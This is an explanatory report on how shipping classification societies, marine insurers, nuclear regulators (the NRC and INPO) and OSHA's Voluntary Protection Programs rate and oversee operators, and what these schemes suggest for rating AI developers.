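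The ship also needs certificates from its flag state, the country where the owner has registered it, confirming that it meets international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. Flag states delegate much of this work to classification societies, so the same society may work for the owner when it grants class and for a government when it issues the safety certificates. Flag states also certify that a ship has insurance against oil pollution, relying on evidence from the club.

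An owner chooses the ship's classification society, insurance club and flag, but not the inspectors in foreign ports, who check the certificates and the ship itself. These inspectors can detain a ship with serious defects until the owner repairs them, and they can ban repeat offenders. A detention may also lead the club to send its own surveyor.

### When the insurance ends

*Conditions of cover*, from the Norwegian club Gard, explains that insurance stops automatically if a classification society withdraws or suspends a ship's class, unless Gard decides to continue it. The owner must also carry out the society's recommendations on time and report any incident that might have damaged the ship, even a grounding on soft mud that left no visible mark.

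An owner that neglects one of these lesser duties cannot claim for anything that happens while the breach lasts, whether or not the breach caused the accident. If a ship damages a pier while one of its fire-safety certificates is out of date, Gard may refuse to pay for the damage.

The rule is more lenient about conduct. If a ship has all its certificates but the crew ignore the procedures behind one of them, Gard cannot use this rule to reject the claim. It mostly tests whether the owner holds the right documents, much like NEIL's rule on INPO membership.

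Clubs can soften this blunt penalty in several ways. Gard can waive the requirements for a particular ship, but expects strong reasons. The Swedish Club ends the insurance at once if a ship loses class, but for some lesser breaches it can reduce the payment instead of refusing it. American Club's *Surveys / Technical* describes the defect exclusion, which keeps the penalty roughly in proportion to the defect. If the club's surveyor finds leaking hatch covers, for example, the club can refuse claims that arise from the leaks and go on insuring the ship against everything else. The exclusion usually lasts until the ship passes another inspection.

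A condition of cover can also hurt people who had no part in the breach, because an insurer that refuses to pay the owner may leave the victims with nothing. The 1992 international convention on oil pollution from tankers deals with this by letting victims claim directly from the insurer, which cannot use most of its defences against the owner to avoid paying them.

### What the clubs inspect for themselves

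The clubs require their own surveys of some ships rather than relying on class alone. UK P&I Club's *Condition surveys* lists reasons for a compulsory survey, including a ship's age (over ten years), a claim that may have come from poor maintenance, a warning from port inspectors and a change of classification society. The survey rule in Gard's *Conditions of cover* requires one for most ships from the age of 12, and the owner must fix what the surveyor finds to stay insured. The programmes are fairly large, with one club carrying out 461 surveys in 2024, according to Shipowners' Club's *What is the Condition Survey Programme?*.

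The club also insists on choosing the surveyor. Dunbar (2025), in *Vessel Condition Surveys*, warned members of the West club that the club would not accept surveys they had arranged themselves, and that any restriction on their cover would stay in place until it had organised another survey. A shipowner can therefore choose the classification society but not the insurer's surveyor.

Premiums depend more on the member's own history than on the ship's class. Britannia P&I Club (2025) adjusts each member's rates for its individual claims record and risk profile. The club uses class to decide whether to insure a ship.

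### How the clubs share large claims

Each club has good reason to care which ships the others accept, because the clubs share any claim above $10 million. The table shows the arrangement for the policy year that began in February 2026, based on Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025).

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The club that insures the ship |
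| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs in the Group |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers, with a share for Hydra, the Group's own reinsurance company |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers that cover the Group's "collective overspill" |
| Above $3.35 billion | The clubs, from their reserves or by charging their members |

The last of these payments, an overspill call, resembles the retrospective assessment in nuclear power. Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse* explains that a member would owe, for each of its ships, at most 2.5 percent of a sum that an international convention sets by tonnage. If the club whose member caused the accident could collect only 80 percent of its share, the other clubs' contributions would also fall to 80 percent. The victims might then not be fully compensated, even if every other club's members could pay.

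No club has ever made an overspill call, but one accident has come close to forcing one. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. The ship's owner and operator agreed to pay Maryland $2.25 billion (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). Rosanes, in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (2026), puts the total claim at over $2.8 billion and expects it to grow. It is the first claim to reach the overspill reinsurance, of which only about $300 million remains.

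One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million of the claim, and the clubs covered that amount until the reinsurer agreed to pay. They could afford to because they had combined free reserves of $6.8 billion. A new pool without such reserves would have had to bill its members immediately.

Owners pay for the shared reinsurance according to the type and tonnage of their ships, regardless of how safely they run them. Gard lists a single rate per gross ton for each type of vessel. The rate for container ships is $1.02, up 15 percent in a year when the rates for most other types fell. The owner of a 95,000-ton container ship, roughly the size of the Dali, therefore pays about $97,000 a year. The Group adjusts the rates for the claims history of each type of ship, so careful owners still help pay for other owners' accidents.

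### Owners who change societies

Shipowners pay the classification societies, which compete for ships and so have a reason to be lenient. This is a general problem with ratings that the client pays for. Gard acknowledges that an owner who disagrees with a society about repairs may move the ship to a less demanding one. It therefore approves societies individually and wants to know about every outstanding repair when a member switches societies.

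Two oil spills turned this weakness into a political issue in Europe. The Erika, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It had moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA the year before. In November 2002 the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker, broke up off north-west Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes. ABS had completed the ship's last annual survey six months earlier. Both ships were in class when they broke up, so their owners had met the condition for their insurance.

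The societies' association already had a procedure for ships that changed society, and it tightened the procedure after the Erika. The European Union strengthened its law in 2001 and replaced it in 2009 with Regulation 391/2009 and a related directive. Under the regulation, the old society must give the new one the ship's complete history. The new society cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed all overdue surveys and repairs, so owners can no longer escape overdue repairs by switching.

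The regulation applies to societies that want to certify ships on behalf of EU governments. Shipowners may not control such a society, and it may not depend heavily on one company for revenue. The European Commission can fine it up to 5 percent of its average annual turnover for this work or withdraw its recognition. A society that lost recognition could no longer work for any EU flag, so it risks losing much more through lax surveys than one client's fees.

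P&I clubs also changed their own checks. In 2006 the Group's clubs agreed on common triggers for surveys and added a survey requirement for ships aged ten years or more that carried heavy fuel oil, the cargo of both the Erika and the Prestige (UK P&I Club, *Club Condition Surveys*, 2006). In *Changes to the Clubs Condition Survey Programme* (2024), Gillespie told members of another club that the Group's technical committee had reviewed the risk and dropped this requirement.

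### Whether victims can sue the society

A classification society might be more careful if it had to compensate people harmed by an unsafe ship it approved. Courts have disagreed about whether it should have to.

In *The Nicholas H* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a classification society owed no duty of care to cargo owners. A surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) had first called for permanent repairs to a cracked hull, then let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank within days. The cargo owners recovered only a small part of their loss from the shipowner, whose liability was limited, and sued NKK for the rest. Most of the judges thought that a duty to cargo owners would upset the established division of risk between them and shipowners. They also feared that societies would need another layer of insurance and might protect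 themselves by avoiding the old and damaged ships that most need a survey.

US courts have interpreted classification societies' liability more narrowly. In *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003), a federal appeals court held NKK liable to the buyer of a ship because the society knew that this buyer would rely on its certificate. In 2012, another federal appeals court rejected Spain's claim against ABS over the Prestige because Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. The court did not decide whether a society owes coastal states any duty.

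French courts went furthest, convicting RINA over the Erika because it had renewed the ship's class certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards. France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction in 2012 and left RINA jointly liable, with other defendants, for damages of about €200 million. RINA had argued that it shared the legal immunity of Malta, the ship's flag state. The EU's Court of Justice was later sceptical of that argument in a separate case about a Red Sea ferry disaster. It ruled in 2020 that certifying ships does not normally count as exercising public power, so victims' relatives could sue RINA in Italy. It did not decide whether RINA was at fault.

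EU law gives governments more certain protection than it gives victims. If a court makes a government pay for a classification society's gross negligence, the government can recover the money from the society. For ordinary negligence, the government may cap what the society owes, but the cap must be at least €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. These minimums are far below the cost of a large oil spill.

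### How port inspectors score the societies

European port inspectors also hold classification societies to account, by recording how often they find serious defects in each society's ships. They work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement among most European coastal states and Canada. They carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18 percent, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

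Only some detentions count against the society. The inspector uses the Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)* to decide whether the society should have caught the defect. ("Recognised organisation" is the official term for a society that certifies ships for a flag state.) Serious corrosion or cracking counts unless it clearly developed after the last survey. Faulty equipment counts if the society surveyed it less than 90 days earlier, or if the fault must already have existed at the survey. Accidental damage and missing equipment that was probably stolen do not count.

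The Paris MoU then compares the number of these detentions over three years with two limits:

Upper limit = N × p + 0.5 + z√(N × p × (1 − p))

Lower limit = N × p − 0.5 − z√(N × p × (1 − p))

N is the number of inspections of the society's ships. The allowed detention rate, p, is 2 percent, and z is 1.645, for 95 percent statistical confidence. A society scores low if it is above the upper limit, high if it is at or below the lower limit, and medium otherwise. It needs at least 60 inspections to receive a score.

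DNV had 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. A rate of 2 percent would be 367 detentions, and the limits are 335 and 399. The table compares DNV with four other societies for 2023 to 2025.

| Society | Inspections | Detentions counted against it | Lower and upper limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 335 and 399 | High |
| NKK | 8,908 | 42 | 156 and 200 | High |
| Intermaritime Certification Services | 78 | 0 | 0 and 4 | High |
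| Croatian Register of Shipping | 220 | 1 | 0 and 8 | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 1 and 10 | Low |

In all, 11 societies scored high and 18 medium. Three entries scored low, one of which was a catch-all for "other" organisations.

A score matters to shipowners because it is one of seven factors in the risk profile that determines which ships inspectors target, according to UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010). The others include the ship's age, its flag and its own detention record. Shipinspection.eu's *How are ship risk profiles determined* states that a ship must meet every low-risk criterion to qualify for the low-risk group. An owner who chooses a lenient society may save on repairs but can expect more scrutiny from inspectors in port.

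The scores are still crude. The 2 percent yardstick is so lenient that it barely separates the large societies, although NKK's rate was more than three times DNV's. The Paris MoU reports a measurable decline in the quality of certain societies, but none has changed category as a result. Luck strongly affects the scores of small societies. One that exactly matched the 2 percent yardstick would have about a one-in-five chance of getting through 78 inspections without a detention, and so of scoring high.

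From 6 July 2027, the method set out in Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* will compare each society's detention rate with the overall average. A society below the average will score high, and one with at least twice the average will score low. On the 2023–2025 figures, the average was about 0.41 percent, so NKK, at 0.47 percent, would drop to medium. Most societies that now score medium would drop to low, though the Paris MoU plans separate criteria for the smallest ones.

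Inspectors will also stop judging whether the society was to blame. They will link each defect to the relevant certificate, and the detention will count against the society that issued or endorsed it. This removes a source of argument, but a society may lose marks for damage that occurred after a sound survey. Because the standard will move with the average, a decline across the industry would not lower any society's score.

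Even a perfect score of this kind would measure defects rather than accidents. It compares one inspection with another done by people the owner does not pay. This is a weaker test than comparing class with later losses, but it produces results much sooner, because port inspectors detain hundreds of ships a year, while tankers rarely break in two.

### What a rater of companies could borrow

Several of these rules could apply outside shipping. An insurer can approve raters individually, choose its own inspectors and demand to see every outstanding recommendation when a client changes rater. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) already uses P&I clubs as a model for AI risk pools.

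The measurements are harder to transfer. A surveyor can check a steel plate's thickness against a settled minimum, but no such minimum exists for a company's safety practice. The Paris MoU's criteria reflect this difficulty. Corrosion counts against the classification society by default, but a failure in how the crew manage safety counts only if there is clear evidence that it existed at an audit within the previous 90 days. If inspectors struggle to tell when a ship's safety management went wrong, they would find it even harder with a company that changes its products every few months.

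Scoring the raters also takes many inspections. If a rater evaluated six AI developers once a year, and someone else then checked each evaluation, it would take ten years to reach the Paris MoU's minimum of 60 inspections. Having a single rater like INPO would prevent clients from shopping for leniency, but there would be no other rater to compare it with.

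## What the nuclear regulator did with the industry's ratings

Governments openly let classification societies issue ships' safety certificates on their behalf. The NRC has no such general arrangement with INPO, but critics have long claimed that it relies on INPO's evaluations anyway. In April 1990 a citizens' group opposed to the Nine Mile Point 1 reactor in New York complained that INPO was operating "in lieu of the NRC" while keeping its findings secret. One of the state's senators forwarded the complaint to the agency (D'Amato 1990).

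Whether the group was right depends on what counts as relying on a rating. A regulator may simply compare a rating with its own inspectors' findings, cut back its own work because the rater does something similar, or use the rating to decide whether to license a plant or shut one down. The NRC read INPO's evaluations and dropped some of its own work because of them, but there is little evidence that it used them in licensing or shutdown decisions.

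That evidence mostly concerns INPO's written reports, not its grades from 1 to 5. The 1988 and 2007 agreements between INPO and the NRC gave NRC staff access to the reports but did not mention the grades.

### GAO's review

In May 1990, two members of Congress asked GAO to examine the relationship between the NRC and INPO. Between June 1990 and February 1991, GAO staff reviewed the INPO documents in the NRC's files, interviewed officials at both organisations, and read congressional hearings, court cases and the agreements between the two. They found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC staff said they would use the reports in "rare instances" but could not name one.

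The NRC had only recently required its inspectors to read the reports. In April 1990 a House subcommittee complained that the agency had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports on the plant's safety. The NRC replied that its staff did not need to read every INPO document because plant owners already had to report serious violations and defects. It still tightened its rules that August.

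The new rules applied to resident inspectors, the NRC staff who work permanently at each plant. They had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant, check that it broadly agreed with the NRC's findings, tell their superiors about major disagreements, and make sure the owner had reported any significant safety problem. But they could not keep an evaluation, copy it for colleagues or base regulatory action on it.

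These restrictions also make reliance hard to detect. An inspector who read that a plant's maintenance was weak could inspect maintenance more closely the following week without recording why. The rules also changed during GAO's review, so its findings are a better guide to NRC policy in 1990 than to what inspectors had done in the 1980s. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already. If so, inspectors had little need to rely on the reports, but the NRC was suspected of relying on an industry body and had good reason to say this.

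### The inspections that the NRC cut

GAO found an earlier case in which INPO's work replaced some of the NRC's. The NRC sent teams of experienced inspectors to judge how well a plant's managers controlled areas such as operations, maintenance and training. It made three of these inspections in 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 it cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations. NRC inspectors had accompanied some of INPO's teams and thought the teams' work was more comprehensive than the NRC's.

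The cut was tiny compared with the roughly 6,000 other inspections the NRC carried out each year. But these team inspections were partly meant to judge how effective INPO was, so cutting them made it harder for the NRC to tell whether its confidence in INPO was still justified.

The NRC abolished the team inspections a few years later for an unrelated reason. One inspection had failed to reveal the risk of equipment failures that later occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, so the agency switched to inspections that examined the hardware more closely.

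### Warnings that the public did not see

When a fault at one plant might affect others, the NRC can send their owners an information notice, which it also publishes. INPO sends its members similar warnings in private. GAO learned that over two years the NRC had decided not to issue about 12 notices because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC was issuing about 90 a year, so it dropped roughly 6 percent of the notices it would otherwise have published.

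In February 1990, NRC staff were drafting a notice about a type of relief valve that had caused trouble at three plants. A badly adjusted valve could leak, disable a safety system and make it harder to shut the reactor down safely. The staff abandoned the draft because INPO had sent out its own report. They also dropped a notice about a loss of outside power at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where a maintenance crew had put a jumper cable in the wrong place.

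Plant operators lost little, because INPO had told them about the problems. The public could still read the reports that owners must file on individual events, but could not learn that the NRC thought the same fault might exist at other plants. Someone living near a fourth plant with the same valve would have had no reason to ask about it.

The NRC also sometimes skipped a notice when a reactor manufacturer had issued a warning, but in those cases it published the manufacturer's report. It could not publish INPO's reports because it had promised to keep them confidential. INPO argued that publicity would make companies less candid and more inclined to aim only for the legal minimum. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices regardless of what INPO had sent out, but did not ask INPO to publish anything.

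### The agreement between the NRC and INPO

The two bodies set out how they work together in a memorandum of agreement, which they have revised several times. The October 1988 version was in force during GAO's review. NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) replaced a 2005 version. Neither the 1988 nor the 2007 text is legally binding, and the NRC may depart from them whenever its duties require.

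Under both, NRC staff can read evaluation reports at the plant or at INPO's office in Atlanta. They can also watch an evaluation if the plant's owner agrees, although an observer from an NRC regional office would not normally visit a plant in that region. If an INPO evaluation leads a company to discover that it has broken a rule, the NRC treats the violation as one the company found itself.

| Subject | 1988 | 2007 |
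|---|---|---|
| Public notices | The NRC checks INPO's reports to see whether a notice is needed | An INPO report may influence the decision but cannot be the only reason to skip a notice |
| Overlapping work | The NRC intends to minimise "evaluations or appraisals" that duplicate INPO's | The NRC intends to minimise "inspections" that duplicate INPO's |
| Problems that INPO finds | The NRC mainly pursues potentially significant safety problems that it has no other reasonable way to deal with | The NRC pursues only significant safety problems of this kind |
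| INPO's visits to training programmes | NRC staff expect to observe about 20 percent | NRC staff observe at least one a year |

The 2007 rule on notices partly follows GAO's recommendation, but still lets the NRC treat a private warning as a reason not to publish a notice. The other changes mostly give INPO more freedom. The new wording on overlapping work may matter less than it appears to, because the NRC had long before abolished the team appraisals that the older text probably referred to.

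INPO also has to pass some information to the NRC. Under the 2007 agreement, it tells the agency which events it considers significant and supplies its reports on them. According to INPO's contribution to the national report that the NRC published in May 2026, INPO first alerts a company's managers to a violation so that they can report it themselves. If they do not, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. The oil spill commission adds in *Changing Business as Usual* that INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

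These duties would not necessarily alert the NRC to every badly rated plant, because a plant can get a poor grade without breaking a rule.

The NRC relies more openly on INPO for data. Its inspection scheme uses operating figures that INPO collects, so companies don't have to submit them twice. For one set of performance indicators, the NRC agreed in 2007 to check a plant's figures with the plant's owner before using them in a decision about that plant. The NRC therefore trusted INPO more to keep records than to judge safety.

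NEIL now has fuller access to INPO's evaluations than the 1990 rules gave NRC inspectors. According to INPO's account in the NRC report, INPO's members have instructed it to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports, which the insurer reviews for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant. In 2011, NEIL received no copies, according to the oil spill commission.

### Accreditation of training

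The regulator formally relies on INPO most in training. A federal rule of April 1993, 10 CFR 50.120, governs the training and qualification of nuclear plant staff. The 2007 agreement describes INPO's accreditation as "a means but not a requirement" for meeting it. But INPO expects all its members to maintain accredited programmes, so few companies are likely to try to comply another way.

The company first evaluates its own training, with INPO's help. A team from INPO and the industry then visits the plant and writes a report. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which belongs to INPO's training academy but makes its own decisions, can grant, defer or withdraw accreditation, or put a programme on probation. Programmes now come up for renewal every six years, compared with about every four in 1988.

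The NRC has some influence over this process. In 2007 it could nominate outsiders to the board with full voting rights, and its staff could attend selected meetings, though not the private deliberations. Former NRC executives also take part. But the agency avoids naming INPO's training documents as a way to comply with its rules, because doing so could turn a private body's standards into law.

Accreditation is pass/fail, like a ship's class, but the NRC responds to problems less abruptly than a marine insurer does. When the board puts a programme on probation, the NRC lets the company correct the weaknesses under the academy's supervision. It asks the company to report any change in its accreditation promptly.

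According to the 2007 agreement, recognising accreditation reduces the NRC's own evaluations and inspections. The NRC still examines reactor operators before licensing them and can inspect training where necessary. The examinations also give it a check on the accreditors, because if many candidates from an accredited programme failed, the NRC would have reason to doubt the board's judgment. It has no comparable test for INPO's overall grade.

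### Peach Bottom

The best-known case of INPO and the NRC acting together began in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors started reporting widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, so it arranged more inspections, met the company's officials and sent letters explaining its concerns in more detail.

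According to the oil spill commission, these concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a recovery plan to the NRC to restart the plant. INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO criticized the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

This seems at odds with what NRC staff told GAO two or three years later, when they could not name a time the agency had used an INPO evaluation report in its oversight. Both accounts could be true if INPO raised its concerns with the NRC directly, or if the NRC based its order on its own evidence. The oil spill commission's account is only a paragraph long and leaves out what the NRC's own inspectors had found, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the shutdown.

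INPO's role after the shutdown is clearer. It had no legal power to keep the plant closed, but its panel could tell the NRC that experienced operators thought the recovery plan would fail. Philadelphia Electric would have found this harder to dismiss than criticism from a regulator alone. Yet more than three years passed between INPO's first reports and the executives' departure. Peer pressure evidently had not been enough to get the plant fixed quickly, and the shutdown order gave the company a much stronger reason to change.

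### Fewer NRC inspections from 2026

The NRC is now cutting its inspections far more deeply than it did in 1982. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to make its oversight of reactors less burdensome and to rewrite most of its rules (Executive Order 14300). In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues support a more efficient NRC but warn that the reforms could damage public confidence in nuclear safety.

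*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. The routine programme took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, so the cut would leave roughly 1,250. The NRC's commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (NRC, 2026) includes security inspections in the 38 percent. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that the plan reduces security inspection resources by about half.

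The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than King proposed. These inspections averaged 280 hours a year at each site, and King wanted to replace them with an annual inspection of 175 hours. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), which sent the commissioners' decision to the staff, calls for that inspection only once every three years, or about 58 hours a year on average.

King justified the cuts with the industry's improved record, not INPO's grades. For example, the number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, and there have been about half as many sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 as in the early 2000s, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. In 1982, by contrast, the NRC cut its team inspections because INPO was doing similar work.

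The changes may still make INPO more important, particularly in training. King proposed halving the number of training sessions and operating tests that inspectors sample, and reviewing less of the material that plants use to re-examine their licensed operators. The NRC would then know less at first hand about how accredited programmes perform.

INPO also cited the industry's better performance when it made its full visits less frequent in 2021. The NRC and INPO, which were supposed to check plants independently, have therefore both cut back based on much the same record. Some safeguards remain against a decline that both could miss. The NRC plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and INPO monitors performance data continuously.

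The commissioners also allowed staff to adjust the inspection programme again if safety declines significantly. But they did not ask for an immediate review of the agreement with INPO. Herrera told staff to wait until they have assessed the combined effect of the reforms, which they aim to do by December 2028, before considering whether the agreement needs updating.

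## Lighter regulation for operators with good ratings

Because the NRC based its latest cut in inspection hours on the whole industry's record, a poorly run plant gets the same reduction in routine inspections as a well-run one.

Earned relief depends on an operator's own record or rating. The operator must still obey the same rules, and the regulator can send inspectors back if the operator's performance slips. Deregulation, by contrast, removes a rule or a check for all operators, whatever their records.

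A legal safe harbour is a law that gives a company immunity from particular lawsuits or penalties, or at least a strong defence against them, if the company meets certain conditions. It may leave the victims of an accident without compensation, whereas earned relief leaves them free to sue.

### Why sorting companies can work

The economist Winston Harrington set out the best-known theory in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). American companies seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors rarely visited or fined them. Harrington showed that a regulator could get more compliance out of small fines by inspecting one group of companies lightly and another heavily, and moving companies between the groups according to what inspectors found.

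Suppose obeying a rule costs a factory $100,000 a year, the fine for breaking it is $200,000, and the regulator can afford 16 inspections a year for 100 factories. If it spreads the inspections evenly, each factory has a 16 percent chance of being inspected, and a factory that breaks the rule faces an expected fine of $32,000 a year. That is less than the cost of obeying, so all the factories break the rule.

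Now suppose the regulator sorts the factories into two groups. Each year, factories in the light group have a 10 percent chance of inspection, and those in the heavy group have a 40 percent chance. If inspectors catch a factory in the light group breaking the rule, it pays no fine but moves to the heavy group. A factory caught there pays the fine and stays, while one that inspectors find obeying the rule returns to the light group.

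A factory that always breaks the rule ends up in the heavy group for good and pays an average of $80,000 a year in fines. That is less than the cost of obeying, so the fines alone would not change its behaviour. But a factory that obeys while in the heavy group leaves it after an average of two and a half years. It then spends about ten years in the light group, breaking the rule at no cost until inspectors catch it. It pays $250,000 over 12.5 years, or $20,000 a year, which makes this the cheapest strategy.

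In the long run, about 20 factories are in the heavy group at any time, and all of them comply. The regulator carries out the same total number of inspections as before, about eight a year in each group, but compliance has risen from zero to 20 percent.

However, all 80 factories in the light group are breaking the rule. Fining them too would help only a little, because a 10 percent chance of a $200,000 fine would persuade only factories that could comply for less than $20,000 a year. The promise of lighter treatment improves behaviour among companies that don't yet have it, but the model gives no reason to trust companies already in the light group. The model also assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit, which is easier with a smokestack than with a company's safety culture.

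### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. Since 1982, its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) have exempted worksites with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects these worksites after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a site that wanted to join needed a safety management system that had been running for at least a year, no open enforcement case and no wilful violations in the previous three years. Its injury and illness rate had to be below its industry's average for at least one of the three most recent years. OSHA then sent three to five staff for about four days to interview employees, walk through the site and check the injury figures.

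Trained volunteers from other member sites could carry out parts of this review, so VPP has an element of peer rating. In August 2025 OSHA called these volunteers the "backbone" of the programme. They let the agency reach more sites than its staff could alone.

OSHA re-examined sites at the top level, Star, only every three to five years. Between visits, it relied mainly on the injury rates and self-assessments that sites sent in each year.

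GAO examined what happened after 32 workers died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA had expelled none of the sites. Five withdrew voluntarily, OSHA put another five on conditional status for a year, and it let 17 stay until their next scheduled review. It had not yet reviewed the other three because its investigations were unfinished. One of the 17 had three separate deaths. Another site kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious.

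Sites rarely lost their exemption after a death. That is more damaging than the number of deaths, since 32 in almost six years is not obviously a bad record for a programme that covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008. OSHA let its regional administrators decide whether a site kept its exemption, and it did not require them to record what they had done. Headquarters also set the regions annual targets for new members, so they had a clear reason to admit sites and little reason to remove them. The number of sites doubled in five years.

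OSHA was also lax about injury rates. In 2007, 12 percent of sites had a three-year average injury rate above their industry's, including one with a rate of 10.0 against an industry average of 2.4. OSHA was supposed to make such sites produce a plan to reduce their rates, but its headquarters did not check whether its regional offices had done this.

The rates were unreliable. Of the sites GAO could compare, 35 percent had reported a different rate from the one OSHA noted during its visit. On almost 80 percent of visits, regional staff could not check the rates properly because they had not first obtained the approval they needed to see medical records. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries.

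After the report, Barab (2009), in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, ordered OSHA's regional offices to change how they ran the programme.

### Do VPP members have fewer injuries?

OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,006 member sites outside construction. On average, their rates were 53 percent below those of their industries, and 59 percent below for injuries serious enough to keep someone off work or restrict their duties. OSHA estimates that these sites avoided 3,605 injuries that year.

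This comparison is weak evidence that membership makes a site safer. OSHA admits sites partly because their injury rates are low, so members would compare well with their industries even if the programme had no effect. The estimate of avoided injuries assumes that every member would otherwise have been average, which is unlikely for sites that had to be better than average to join. If some sites also under-report injuries to keep their status, the true gap is smaller than the reported one.

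A better study would compare members with similar sites that had not joined, and follow both groups from before the members applied. GAO found that OSHA had never made such a comparison. OSHA received a study from the polling company Gallup in 2005, but only 34 percent of the sites completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and two-thirds of the report dealt with mentoring and outreach. After more than 40 years, it is still uncertain whether VPP prevents injuries or mainly recognises sites that already have few.

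The programme continues but seems to have shrunk. OSHA's 2024 figures cover 1,056 sites under federal jurisdiction, including construction, compared with 1,543 in the federal programme at the end of 2008. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), in force since 16 June, requires safety systems to have seven core elements instead of four. Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems* reports that the manual also creates a new status, VPP Elite, for sites that have held Star status for at least 15 years in a row, among other criteria. A long record is some evidence of good management, but weaker evidence if a site could have kept its Star status despite failures like those GAO found.

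### Why the NRC stopped grading plants by judgment

The NRC once graded plants itself, through the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Its staff periodically scored each plant from 1 to 3 in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. A score of 1 could lead to fewer inspections in that area, so plants could earn lighter regulation based on expert judgment, similar to the judgment behind INPO's overall grade.

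Plant owners thought the system was arbitrary. According to Longstreth and colleagues, a team of social scientists hired by the NRC in 1982 had already found subjectivity in the staff's assessments. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported that 41 percent of the plant employees it surveyed described NRC retaliation for refusing its requests. Utilities had commissioned that study, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors had no clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

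GAO, by contrast, thought the NRC was too lenient. Its 1997 report, excerpted in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, criticised the "Watch List" that the NRC used alongside SALP to single out plants in decline. The NRC added the Salem plant in New Jersey only after its owner had shut it down over safety problems. It never added the Cooper plant in Nebraska, whose owner shut it down in 1994 for similar reasons. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen found ten unlisted plants whose performance indicators resembled those of listed plants.

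These criticisms are compatible, because a system without clear criteria can be too harsh on one plant and too lenient on another. They peaked in 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted an approach based on risk and performance. The NRC replaced SALP with the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. King now says people saw SALP as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency.

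### Colours and columns

The Reactor Oversight Process replaces the overall grade with rules that link specific problems to specific responses. Its evidence comes from performance indicators that plants report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and from what NRC inspectors find on site. Each indicator and finding gets a colour for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high.

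The colours determine a plant's column in a public table called the action matrix. The version below comes from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does beyond routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green, apart from white findings that the plant identified itself | Nothing |
| 2 | One or more other white results | Inspects how the plant explained and corrected the problem |
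| 3 | One yellow | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | Inspects the whole plant's performance and safety culture, and gets written commitments to improve |
| 5 | The NRC loses confidence that the owner can run the plant safely | Orders a shutdown |

Even a plant in the first column receives the full programme of routine inspections, called the baseline, so a good record exempts it only from extra inspections. A good VPP record removes the routine inspections too. The NRC's approach costs more but gives the agency regular chances to notice that a good plant is getting worse.

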